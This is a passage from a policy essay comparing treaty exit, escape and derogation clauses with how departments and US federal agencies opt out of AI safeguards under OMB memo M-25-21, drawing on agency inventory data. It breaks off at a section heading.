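In this version of the model, no state leaves, because the stronger members stop just short of driving the weak state out. A withdrawal clause may therefore protect states even if they hardly ever use it. A right to switch off a vendor's policy could protect customers in the same way. Microsoft has tightened its security defaults since its first customers accepted them, and it presumably has to consider how many would opt out if it went too far.

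The model predicts that exit clauses will be more common where a state can be outvoted. Daßler and colleagues checked this in 264 organisations founded between 1944 and 2014. Exit clauses existed in 41% of organisations that required unanimous decisions, 57% of those where a majority could decide, and 77% of those where some members had more votes than others. Daßler and colleagues don't claim that the voting rule causes the clause. The pattern fits the idea that states want a way out when they lack a veto, but it doesn't show that the clause persuaded any state to join.

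Peacock and colleagues come closer to testing that in a study of 619 environmental treaties. They found that states were more likely to sign a treaty with a notice period of more than 12 months than one with exactly 12. The insurance argument alone would predict the opposite, because longer notice makes it harder to leave. Each state may also have wanted assurance that the others couldn't leave suddenly, which matters a good deal when one country can benefit from another's efforts to reduce pollution.

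The evidence is thin, because only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had such long notice periods. States also preferred notice periods like those they had accepted before, perhaps because the same officials advised on one treaty after another. Some of these choices may therefore reflect habit more than calculation about exit.

### Which states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that leaving an organisation is often a last attempt to change it. States are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have moved away from those of other members, and when their relative power is declining. A declining state has a reason to press for change now, because its position will be weaker later. Populism and nationalism do not consistently predict withdrawal.

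By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, because it objected to the rates it received for delivering foreign post. It won better terms and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. A notice period can therefore give the other members time to fix the problem as well as to prepare for the departure.

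About half of the states that leave an organisation later return, so although an exit clause legally ends membership permanently, many states use it more like a long suspension.

It is less clear whether stronger institutions make members more likely to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Bang-Jensen finds that states are more likely to leave treaties that set precise obligations or delegate authority to another body. The findings may differ because the two studies cover different kinds of agreement.

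Bang-Jensen also finds that frequent leavers include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which all take part in many treaties. They left more often even relative to the number of treaties they had joined. Some withdrawals were from early ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting women. Countries with stronger women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave these conventions, and may have had good reason to reject them.

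### What leaving costs

Schmidt estimated how much cooperation a state loses by leaving a treaty. For the first unilateral exit from each of 222 treaties, Schmidt compared states that belonged to the abandoned treaty with similar states that didn't. Schmidt counted how many treaties each state ratified per year, including only treaties the leaver had already joined.

In the seven years after an exit, the leaver's former treaty partners ratified 7.9% fewer of its treaties than the comparison group did. The gap grew from 5.3% after one year to 9.8% after four. The effect is modest. The average treaty had about 25 members, which together would normally have made about 368 ratifications of the leaver's treaties in seven years. They made about 29 fewer, or roughly one fewer each.

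The research design rules out some other explanations. The two groups followed similar trends before the exit, and the drop didn't appear when Schmidt repeated the analysis with a false exit date two years earlier. But treaty partners may have differed from the comparison group in ways the data don't record, such as how much they cared about the treaty. The dispute that led to the exit may also have continued afterwards and caused some of the drop.

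States outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour. If leaving gave a country a general reputation for unreliability, these states should have become more cautious too, because exits are public. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal mainly damages relations with the remaining members. Leaving economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, whereas leaving human rights or environmental treaties affected cooperation only in the same field.

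Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find wider damage, with states that leave an organisation losing some of their reputation as reliable partners, including among investors. Schmidt's measure counts only treaty ratifications, so it would miss a loss of investor confidence. Huikuri and Shim cite research showing that foreign investment falls or takes other routes when a country terminates investment treaties, as expected given that those treaties exist to protect investors.

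A state can also stay in a treaty and quietly break it. Schmidt's data don't include states that do this, so we can't tell from them whether quiet violation or open exit harms a state more. Helfer suggests that following the exit procedure may do relatively little harm to a state's reputation, because it shows some respect for the rules. If other members punished open exit heavily, some states would probably violate the treaty secretly instead. Similarly, if a head office made every opt-out burdensome, fewer local deployers might opt out and more might bypass the policy without telling anyone.

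### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful are formal intergovernmental organisations of the kind they study. Many of the 66 are forums, funds or programmes, and a few have no member states. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and is keeping its seats in the most powerful, including the United Nations itself and the World Bank.

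The figure of 66 therefore exaggerates the break. But the long-run average is only three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, so even a handful by one country is a lot. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, and it is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026. It returned after about two decades the first time and five years the second, so a future government may well rejoin.

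Withdrawals from the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, are harder to explain with the bargaining theory. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and had left by the end of February 2026. They wanted to be free to use mines if Russia attacked, rather than to negotiate a better ban, which fits the idea of an exit clause as insurance against a change in circumstances.

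The convention requires a departing state to give "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal" and six months' notice. If the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This prevents a government from dropping the ban during a war, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early.

The five departures reduced the convention's membership of about 165 by only about 3%, and a 97% retention rate would look excellent for a software policy. But all five countries border Russia, and they left just when the treaty had begun to matter to them. The ban probably constrained their defence plans more than those of most other members.

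### Do exits cluster?

The five governments that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty might all have left even if none had influenced the others, although the withdrawals look like a chain reaction. All five faced the same threat, and the defence ministers of four of them had issued a joint statement recommending withdrawal.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits from organisations are isolated. Clusters tend to come at times of upheaval, such as 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the ILO, and 1949–1952, when Eastern European countries left several global bodies. Members may also leave over a shared grievance, as several whaling countries did in the decades after the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling.

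Sometimes one country leaves many agreements. India, Ecuador and Indonesia made 121 of the 176 unilateral terminations of investment treaties that Huikuri and Shim count between 1995 and 2021.

When a powerful member leaves, others are more likely to follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. They may have reacted to Britain's exit or come to the same view of the organisation independently.

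Repeated exits from the same treaty appear to be common in Schmidt's data. Of the 572 unilateral exits, 222 were the first from their treaty and the other 350 came after another state had left. The earlier exits didn't necessarily cause the later ones, some of which may have come decades afterwards.

How a central authority should respond depends on why departments switch off a policy. If ten departments switch off a filter because it blocks their work, the authority needs to fix the filter. But if nine of them did so because the largest department did, talking to that department may be enough.

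### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. This binding treaty aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Leaving the treaty is easy. Under Article 35, a party can give notice at any time without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Notice given on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. Only about a quarter of the environmental treaties that Peacock and colleagues studied had notice periods shorter than a year.

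The convention's main obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also declare whether it will apply these obligations to other companies or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the convention's purpose. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the EU made a declaration on private companies and that Ukraine chose other appropriate measures when it signed in May 2025.

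A party can change its declaration at any time, so a government that had applied the full obligations to companies could switch to its own measures without leaving the convention. A record of withdrawals wouldn't show the change. The declarations may therefore be a better guide to the convention's reach over companies than the number of parties is.

The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force a little over three months after it has them. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Albania signed in June 2026, but a signature alone doesn't count towards either. At the end of that month, the Treaty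 Database still listed no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention had apparently not taken effect.

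## Escape clauses: suspending an obligation without leaving

Some treaties contain an escape clause, which lets a state that can't keep a promise for a year or two suspend the obligation and remain a member. In AI deployments, the nearest equivalent is a waiver with an expiry date, such as six months without the violence filter for the insurer's claims department. An official has to approve a waiver, whereas a state usually decides for itself to use an escape clause and defends the decision afterwards.

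### A clause for trade and a clause for emergencies

The best-known escape clause in trade is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty in which governments agreed to limit their tariffs. It lets a government that has promised a low tariff on shoes, for example, raise that tariff if unforeseen developments lead to a surge in imports that causes or threatens "serious injury" to domestic shoemakers. The government normally has to notify the other members and consult the exporting countries first, but in urgent cases it can act at once and consult afterwards.

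If a government uses the clause to impose a new tariff and the exporting countries don't agree to it, those countries can withdraw concessions of equivalent value, for instance by raising their own tariffs on its wheat. The government can avoid this by offering compensation, such as a lower tariff on something else.

Human rights treaties have a similar clause for emergencies, which lets a government "derogate", or suspend certain rights for a time. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) describes the version in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty. The government must officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and it may restrict rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. It can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It must also tell the UN secretary-general which rights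 it has suspended, why, and when the measures will end. A government that derogates therefore loses no trade but is exposed to scrutiny.

### Why an escape has to cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that trade with each other year after year. Each government faces pressure from its own industries, and the pressure varies unpredictably. In any year, a government would gain some amount B by raising its tariffs while the other country kept its own low. It has three choices:

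- **Comply.** It keeps its tariffs low and gives up B.
- **Escape.** It raises its tariffs, pays a price k, and returns to the agreement the next year.
- **Defect.** It raises its tariffs without paying, and the other country never cooperates again.

Escaping and defecting bring the same immediate gain, so a government choosing between them compares the price with the value of future cooperation. Let C be the average yearly value of staying in the agreement, N the yearly value of a lasting trade war, and δ the weight the government gives to each year relative to the one before. The most it would pay to stay is

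K = (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ)

If C − N is 10 and δ is 0.9, K is 90. (C itself depends on the price, because frequent escapes make the agreement less valuable, but the example ignores this.)

With a price of 60, the government complies whenever B is below 60. If a crisis raises B to 120, it pays 60, protects its industry for a year and then resumes complying. Without an escape clause, the same crisis would end the agreement, because 120 now is worth more to the government than 90 later.

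If the price were only 5, the government would escape whenever B exceeded 5, so the agreement would survive but tariffs would often be high. If the price were 100, the government would never pay it, and the agreement would collapse the first time B passed 90. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the best price is moderate, high enough to discourage routine use but never above K.

The right price also depends on the government. One that expects to lose the next election may care less about the future. If its δ is 0.8, its K is only 40, and a price of 60 would make it leave the agreement in a crisis. Rosendorff and Milner analyse only identical countries, so their model doesn't show how to set one price for very different members. But they expect a government that can resist lobbying to want a higher price than one that can't.

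Making an escape clause burdensome to use helps partly because a government knows more about its own political troubles than other governments do, so it can exaggerate them. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies agreements where governments have this kind of private information. The burden can be a payment, or it can be a waiting period before the government can use the clause again. With a waiting period, a government that uses the clause for a small problem has to go without it for a while.

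In the model, a government pays without being forced because it wants other governments to keep cooperating. The international institution only has to tell them whether it has paid. A central authority could do something similar by publishing a list of current waivers and what each department is doing in place of the waived control.

### When silent breach is cheaper

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments can see when another government breaks the agreement, but a head office often can't see that a department has bypassed a filter. A simplified version of the model, which uses invented numbers and covers only one year, adds the possibility that a breach goes unseen.

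Each party bears a burden if it complies, such as the work it loses because of the filter. It can instead pay k to escape openly, or breach the rule silently and risk a penalty. The expected penalty is the probability of detection times the sanction, so a 40% chance of a sanction of 100 gives an expected penalty of 40. A party complies when its burden is below both k and the expected penalty. Otherwise it chooses the cheaper way out. With burdens spread evenly from 0 to 100, the results are as follows:

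| Price of open escape (k) | Expected penalty for silent breach | Comply | Escape openly | Breach silently |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 40 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 80 | 90 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 30 | 40 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

Nobody uses the escape clause if its price is 80 and the expected penalty for silent breach is 40. Cutting the price to 50 would make no difference, because the price affects behaviour only once it falls below 40.

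Cutting the burden of using the escape clause to 30 lowers compliance from 40% to 30%, but it exposes all the silent breaches. In the adherence formula, retention falls from 100% to 30%, while operation rises from 40% to 100%. The policy was already failing in most departments before the change, but a head office that counted only open departures would think the easier escape had ruined a perfect policy. Head office now knows which departments were failing, and that may be worth ten points of compliance if it uses the information to fix the filter.

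Raising the expected penalty to 90 doubles compliance, but head office might have to raise its detection rate from 40% to 90% to do it. The extra compliance comes from parties with burdens between 40 and 80, who now have to bear those burdens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the control prevents, which the example leaves out.

### Article XIX and its cheaper substitutes

Governments used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, or about 3.3 times a year. Australia, the European Economic Community (EEC), the United States and Canada accounted for 111 of those cases (Bown 2002, *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*).

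Governments often protected their industries by other means. From 1987 to 1994 they took 18 measures under Article XIX but more than 700 antidumping measures. An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that a foreign company allegedly sells at an unfairly low price. The importing country owes no compensation, because it claims to be correcting someone else's misconduct. The two counts aren't fully comparable, since an Article XIX measure is supposed to cover imports from every country and an antidumping measure can single out one exporter. But a ratio of almost 40 to one suggests that many governments preferred the measure that didn't require compensation. This resembles reclassification, where a department relabels its assistant a test system so that it doesn't need a waiver.

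Another substitute was the "voluntary" export restraint, in which the exporting country agreed, often under pressure, to limit its own sales. In a 1984 note quoted in the WTO's guide to the clause's use, *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, GATT's director-general concluded that these deals clearly broke GATT's rules, but that governments had not formally brought them to GATT for examination. Exporters had some reason not to complain, because selling fewer goods at higher prices was often better for them than paying a tariff.

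A government could move from the official route to the unofficial one, as the EEC did in the late 1970s. It used Article XIX to restrict television sets imported into Britain from Korea alone, and many members objected that the clause didn't allow it to single out one country. The EEC ended the measure in 1979, after agreeing a voluntary export restraint.

Rosendorff and Milner cite the popularity of such substitutes as evidence that governments choose less burdensome escapes. The evidence is weaker for their idea that governments give compensation in exchange for an escape. By the WTO's count, governments offered or agreed compensation in ten cases in the 1950s and eight in the 1960s, but in only one in the 1970s and one from 1980 to 1987. According to Helfer, Pelc found that both compensation and retaliation eventually played only a trivial role. But GATT's secretariat reported in 1987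 that governments had invoked the right to retaliate more often as compensation declined. The two accounts may differ partly because some governments threatened retaliation without carrying it out.

If compensation had been the only limit on using the clause, countries should have used it much more often as compensation declined. Pelc argues that governments came to rely on a different check, which requires the escaping country to show that its circumstances meet the treaty's conditions. Other members can challenge that claim, as they did after the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

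A check of this kind works only if somebody examines the claim properly. Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had wrongly used Article XIX to protect American makers of women's felt hats. In 1951 a GATT working party decided that a change in hat fashions was not in itself an unforeseen development, but that the scale of its effect on competition was. The working party couldn't tell whether the injury to the American makers was serious, and gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. A head office judging a department's waiver request may have the same difficulty, because the department knows far more about its own work.

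A 1995 reform provides a rough test of whether governments return to the official escape clause when using it carries a lighter penalty. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT that year, banned voluntary export restraints. It also suspended trading partners' right to retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard if imports had risen in absolute terms. Rosendorff and Milner read these changes as an attempt to make the escape clause more attractive than its substitutes.

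Governments took 20 safeguard measures from 1995 to 2000, again about 3.3 a year. The reform may have prevented a decline, but it clearly didn't lead governments to use safeguards more than antidumping measures, of which they imposed 333 from 1995 to 1997 alone. The users of safeguards did change, with India taking six of the 20 measures and Australia, the EEC and Canada taking none.

Bown attributes this partly to the low cost of losing an antidumping dispute. For example, Australia settled a case with Switzerland over coated paper by ending its provisional duties and refunding what it had collected. A government could therefore protect an industry on doubtful grounds for a while and pay little more than a refund if another country challenged it. This resembles lowering k in the simplified model when a third route is still cheaper.

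Article XIX escapes could also last a long time. The clause allows them only "for such time as may be necessary" and sets no end date. Australia restricted footwear imports from the mid-1970s until the end of 1981. *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties* describes how the postwar trade system combined temporary relief with help for people at home who lost from trade, and argues that the combination works less well than it did. Relief is likely to persist if nobody deals with the problem that prompted it.

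Requiring a good reason for an escape can also change who asks for one. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) criticises the view that a government has a single motive, either legitimate or protectionist. Trade policy comes from bargaining between domestic groups, and an industry that wants protection often allies itself with environmental or public health campaigners whose aims a treaty accepts. Some supporters of an escape may therefore believe in the stated reason while others use it to get protection.

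### Which governments derogate

Hafner-Burton and colleagues found 586 derogations by 33 states from the ICCPR and the European and American human rights conventions. Peru filed 264 of these, many of them to renew an existing state of emergency, because its constitution limits an emergency to 60 days unless the government makes a new declaration. From 1983 to 1992 it filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year. When officials can renew an exemption this easily, an expiry date creates a good record of the exemption but may do little to end it.

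To avoid giving Peru too much weight, the researchers recorded only whether each country had a derogation in force in a given year. They also needed to know when a country could have derogated but didn't, so coders searched the US State Department's annual human rights reports for emergencies, whether or not a government had declared them. For 1977 to 2007, they found 1,193 cases of a treaty member having an emergency in a given year, and members derogated in only about 20% of them.

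Some governments in the other 80% may have handled the emergency without restricting any rights, but others probably restricted rights without telling anyone. The derogation record alone doesn't show which governments did which, just as a list of waivers doesn't show which of the remaining departments still run the filter.

Among countries facing an emergency, stable democracies derogated more often than others, and so did countries where a court could rule on the government's actions. In the full statistical model, each feature roughly doubled the odds of derogating, or slightly more than doubled them. Countries with both had nearly four times the odds of countries with neither. The measure of courts is crude because it records only whether a court had the formal power to review the government, not whether judges dared to use it.

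Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute the pattern to governments' fear of punishment at home. A government that expects voters or judges to punish it for restricting rights can use a derogation to argue that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, while one that faces no such punishment has little reason to draw attention to them. This fits the simplified model, where parties openly use an escape clause only if silently breaching the obligation would leave them worse off. Foreign pressure seemed to matter less, since countries that received more aid from the United States and EU members, or traded more with them, were no more or less likely to derogate.

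Britain's derogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows the political and legal risks of suspending an obligation. The government suspended some protections against detention so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects. The home secretary said he expected voters to criticise him if he got it wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and the European Court of Human Rights later held the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners.

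Most governments that derogated provided useful information. On average, 89% of a country's notices in a given year named the suspended rights and 86% gave an expected duration. Stable democracies were more likely to provide both.

Derogations were not always short, even in democracies. Israel has had one in force since 1991, and Britain had one over Northern Ireland from 1976 to 1984 and another from 1988 to 2001. Across all the countries, derogations tended to last longer where there was more political violence, but neither democracy nor courts reliably predicted their length. Some governments narrowed a derogation before ending it. Turkey suspended several rights in ten provinces in 1990, restored them in some provinces in early 1991, and in 1992 kept only one right suspended in the remaining provinces. A central authority could narrow a waiver in the same way, for instance by limiting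 it to one application once a department has fixed the others.

### What governments do during a derogation

An official notice of suspension doesn't show whether a government keeps to its terms. Neumayer (2013) tests this in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* by comparing rights that governments may suspend with rights they may not. A government that restricts public meetings during an emergency may be using the clause as intended, but if it also tortures more prisoners, the treaty has failed to keep its emergency measures within the permitted limits.

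Helfer reports that Neumayer found autocracies committed more violations during declared emergencies, including violations of some rights that no government may suspend. Democracies showed no increase in violations of either those rights or the ones that can be suspended, which is a little surprising given that they had suspended some rights. They may have used their emergency powers sparingly, or the measures of violations may be too coarse to detect restrictions that affect one region or a few hundred people. The result also doesn't prove that derogating made autocracies more repressive, since the same crisis could have caused both.

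*Pandemic Pass?* examines a different kind of emergency, listing the countries that derogated from the ICCPR for COVID-19 measures. Guatemala derogated 18 times, Peru 17 times and Moldova twice. The study finds that the overall pattern doesn't match the earlier result that democracies are the most likely to derogate.

One possible reason is that many voters and judges accepted lockdowns as necessary, so governments needed legal cover less than when they detained suspects without trial. Governments may also have followed international warnings about the virus. Either way, a pattern drawn mostly from wars, terrorism and unrest may not predict who will use an escape clause in other kinds of crisis.

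*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examines whether governments that were already weakening their democracies abused emergency powers and human rights law. According to the paper, earlier research had not established whether derogating made abuse more likely. The useful comparison is between similar governments that imposed similar restrictions, some with a derogation and some without, because a list of countries can't show whether derogating had that effect.

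### The case against relying on escape clauses

Helfer concludes from the earlier studies that "derogation clauses appear to matter least where they are needed most." In the simplified model, an autocracy with no independent courts might face an expected penalty of 5 for silent breach. It would then use an escape clause only if giving notice imposed a burden below 5, and so small a burden would hardly restrain it.

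Defenders of the clauses can reply that such a government would break the treaty anyway, so removing the clause wouldn't protect anyone. They can also argue that the clause helps in other countries. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think that without it, governments in a crisis would be more likely to restrict rights secretly. This is plausible but hard to test. Comparing the ICCPR with treaties that have no derogation clause wouldn't settle the question, because the main ones include those against genocide and torture, which no emergency can justify.

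The clause also lets critics check what a government does against what it announced. If a government announces that it is restricting public meetings in one region for 12 months, voters and judges can object when police break up a meeting in another region or after the 12 months end. Without the announcement they could still object, but they would first have to establish what the government had done and how long it meant to continue.

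These replies are convincing for countries where somebody can act on the information. In other countries, the clause may do some harm by giving repression an official form. Hafner-Burton and colleagues accept that members who joined a treaty insincerely lose nothing by derogating, and they suggest redesigning the clauses. One option might be to reject any notice that doesn't name the suspended rights and an end date, but a government that no court can restrain could stop sending notices.

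## The US government's AI safeguards and the ways agencies leave them

US federal agencies can suspend the safeguards on their own AI systems much as governments derogate from human rights treaties. They must give written reasons, notify the centre promptly and publish a summary. Hardly any agency is known to have suspended safeguards this way, although many had not documented all of them when they became compulsory in April 2026. Several agencies instead took systems out of the rule's scope.

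The central authority is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also ordered the standard desktop settings of 2007, and the agencies are the deployers. The current rule comes from OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency that uses such AI must:

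- test it before deployment;
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it;
- monitor it for poor performance and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

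Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't comply. The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including facial recognition by police, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. But an agency can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition.

Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt from the safeguards. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI, so the published figures omit much of the government's most dangerous AI.

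### Four ways out

Most agencies must send OMB an inventory of their AI uses every year and publish a version of it. Much of what outsiders know about the four ways agencies leave the safeguards comes from these inventories.

| Way out | Who decides | Who learns of it | What the agency publishes | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver from one or more practices | The agency's chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | OMB, within 30 days | A summary with reasons | No fixed end, but the chief AI officer must certify it every year |
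| Pilot exemption | The chief AI officer | OMB, through the inventory | An inventory entry, without safeguard details | When the pilot ends, with no maximum length |
| Finding that a use is not high-impact | An "appropriate" agency official | The chief AI officer, and OMB on request | A summary with reasons | Never, though the chief AI officer can reopen it |
| Retirement | The agency | OMB, through the next inventory | A "retired" entry in one inventory | Not applicable, because the use has ended |

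A waiver requires the most work. The agency's chief AI officer must conclude, from a risk assessment of the specific system, that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB receives the waiver's scope, justification and evidence but cannot veto it, so the decision rests with an official of the agency that wants the waiver.

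Reclassifying a use requires much less than a waiver does. The memo requires written documentation, but no yearly review and no risk assessment of the kind a waiver needs. It is also inconsistent about how OMB receives these findings. The main text requires chief AI officers to provide them on request, while a table at the end requires agencies to report them directly, along with waivers.

In practice OMB seems to have adopted the looser version. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) asked agencies about findings, extensions and waivers. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a form for waivers but no separate one for findings. OMB can still see that an agency has made a finding, because the inventory has a category for uses that were "presumed high-impact" but that the agency decided were not high-impact.

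The memo's presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of the 15 categories. An agency could therefore argue that its tool isn't a principal basis, so the presumption never applied and the agency doesn't need to write a finding.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares M-25-21 with the previous rule and finds that the pilot exemption is new. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but the memo gives no figures for either. An agency that moves a deployed tool back to a pilot also no longer has to publish details of its safeguards, because OMB requires those details only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

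Retiring a system differs from the other three ways of leaving the safeguards because it ends the use, which the rule requires when an agency can't comply. The public learns little about why an agency retired a system, because the agency only has to list it as retired in one inventory and can then drop it from later ones.

### 206 extensions, then almost no waivers

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memorandum OMB issued in March 2024 under President Biden. M-24-10 required similar practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, with a deadline of 1 December 2024. An agency that couldn't meet the deadline could ask OMB for up to another year if it applied by 15 October, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

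The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that agencies had identified 227 such uses by 16 December 2024, and that 206 of them (91%) had an extension. In granting the extensions, OMB considered why the agency was late, what it would do about the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the system off would interrupt critical services.

The 91% figure may be too high for the government as a whole. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory. The count is probably higher because more agencies had reported by then. If OMB granted no more extensions, the government-wide share was 59%.

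An agency that received an extension may also have completed some of the safeguards. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. If those percentages refer to the same 227 uses, at most 45 lacked an assessment and at most 68 lacked an evaluation, so at least 93 of the 206 extensions covered uses that had both. Some of those uses may have lacked another safeguard, and some agencies may have finished the work after applying in October.

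Vought's memo set a new deadline of April 2026 and kept the waiver, but has no procedure for extending the deadline. Langevin describes the new grounds for a waiver as broader than the old ones. But *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, quotes the same grounds, including the "unacceptable impediment", from the 2024 policy. FedScoop found about 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025. All but three described how the agency would handle waivers, but none of the plans reported that a waiver had been granted.

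Agencies had 16 months between the two deadlines, so some no longer needed relief by April 2026. The two procedures also require agencies to admit different things. An agency that requested an extension only had to admit that it was late, and OMB shared responsibility for the decision. To grant a waiver, a chief AI officer has to sign a statement that a safeguard would do harm or obstruct critical work. An agency that just needed three more months might not have been able to claim either truthfully. In that case, its only proper course was to switch the system off until the safeguard was in place.

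Reclassification was easier than either. As in the price-of-escape example for treaties, an open exit attracts few users when a quieter one costs less.

### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and compared their answers with their inventories. It found one of the few waivers in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department's inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver.

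The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to document, filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. That suggests the deadline had some effect, although the inventory contains only the department's own answers. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory gave less detail on risk management than its 2024 one (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

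Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it with a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements.

Some official statements didn't match the inventories. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired.

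The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services (HHS) neither replied nor posted an update. This left a large gap, because Justice, Homeland Security and HHS had 171 (38%) of the 445 high-impact uses listed in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's file for 2025.

Across the government, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. Where a field was blank, the safeguard may still have existed, but nobody outside the agency could check. AI Analytics found that agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 uses, but many of the 445 were still in development or on trial, and agencies didn't have to answer the question for those.

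### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its first inventory under the new rule in January 2026. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, the inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 108 as not high-impact. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supported a decision.

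Those findings have a large effect on any compliance rate. If all 51 high-impact uses met the requirements, the department could report 100%. If the other 46 were also counted and had no safeguards, the rate would be 53%. The fairest figure is probably between the two, because some of the 46 presumably don't belong in the category.

The department updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. It had generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes, but it had also used three of the four ways out:

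- **Reclassification.** Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard details it had published in January.
- **Return to pilot.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed a tool for reading licence plates as a pilot, although the department says it became operational in September 2025. ICE also removed the safeguard details, all of which had read "in-progress".
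- **Retirement.** ICE retired a tool that scored how likely a noncitizen was to abscond, which it had used since 2019, and another that screened job applicants' résumés.

The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. DHS also explained why it reclassified a database of visa applicants, describing it as an advanced search function.

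The deployment stage recorded in an inventory isn't always reliable. In January ICE listed a translation service as pre-deployment, but the July version gave June 2025 as the date it went into use. The high-impact tool had therefore been running for about a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed.

### Correction or avoidance?

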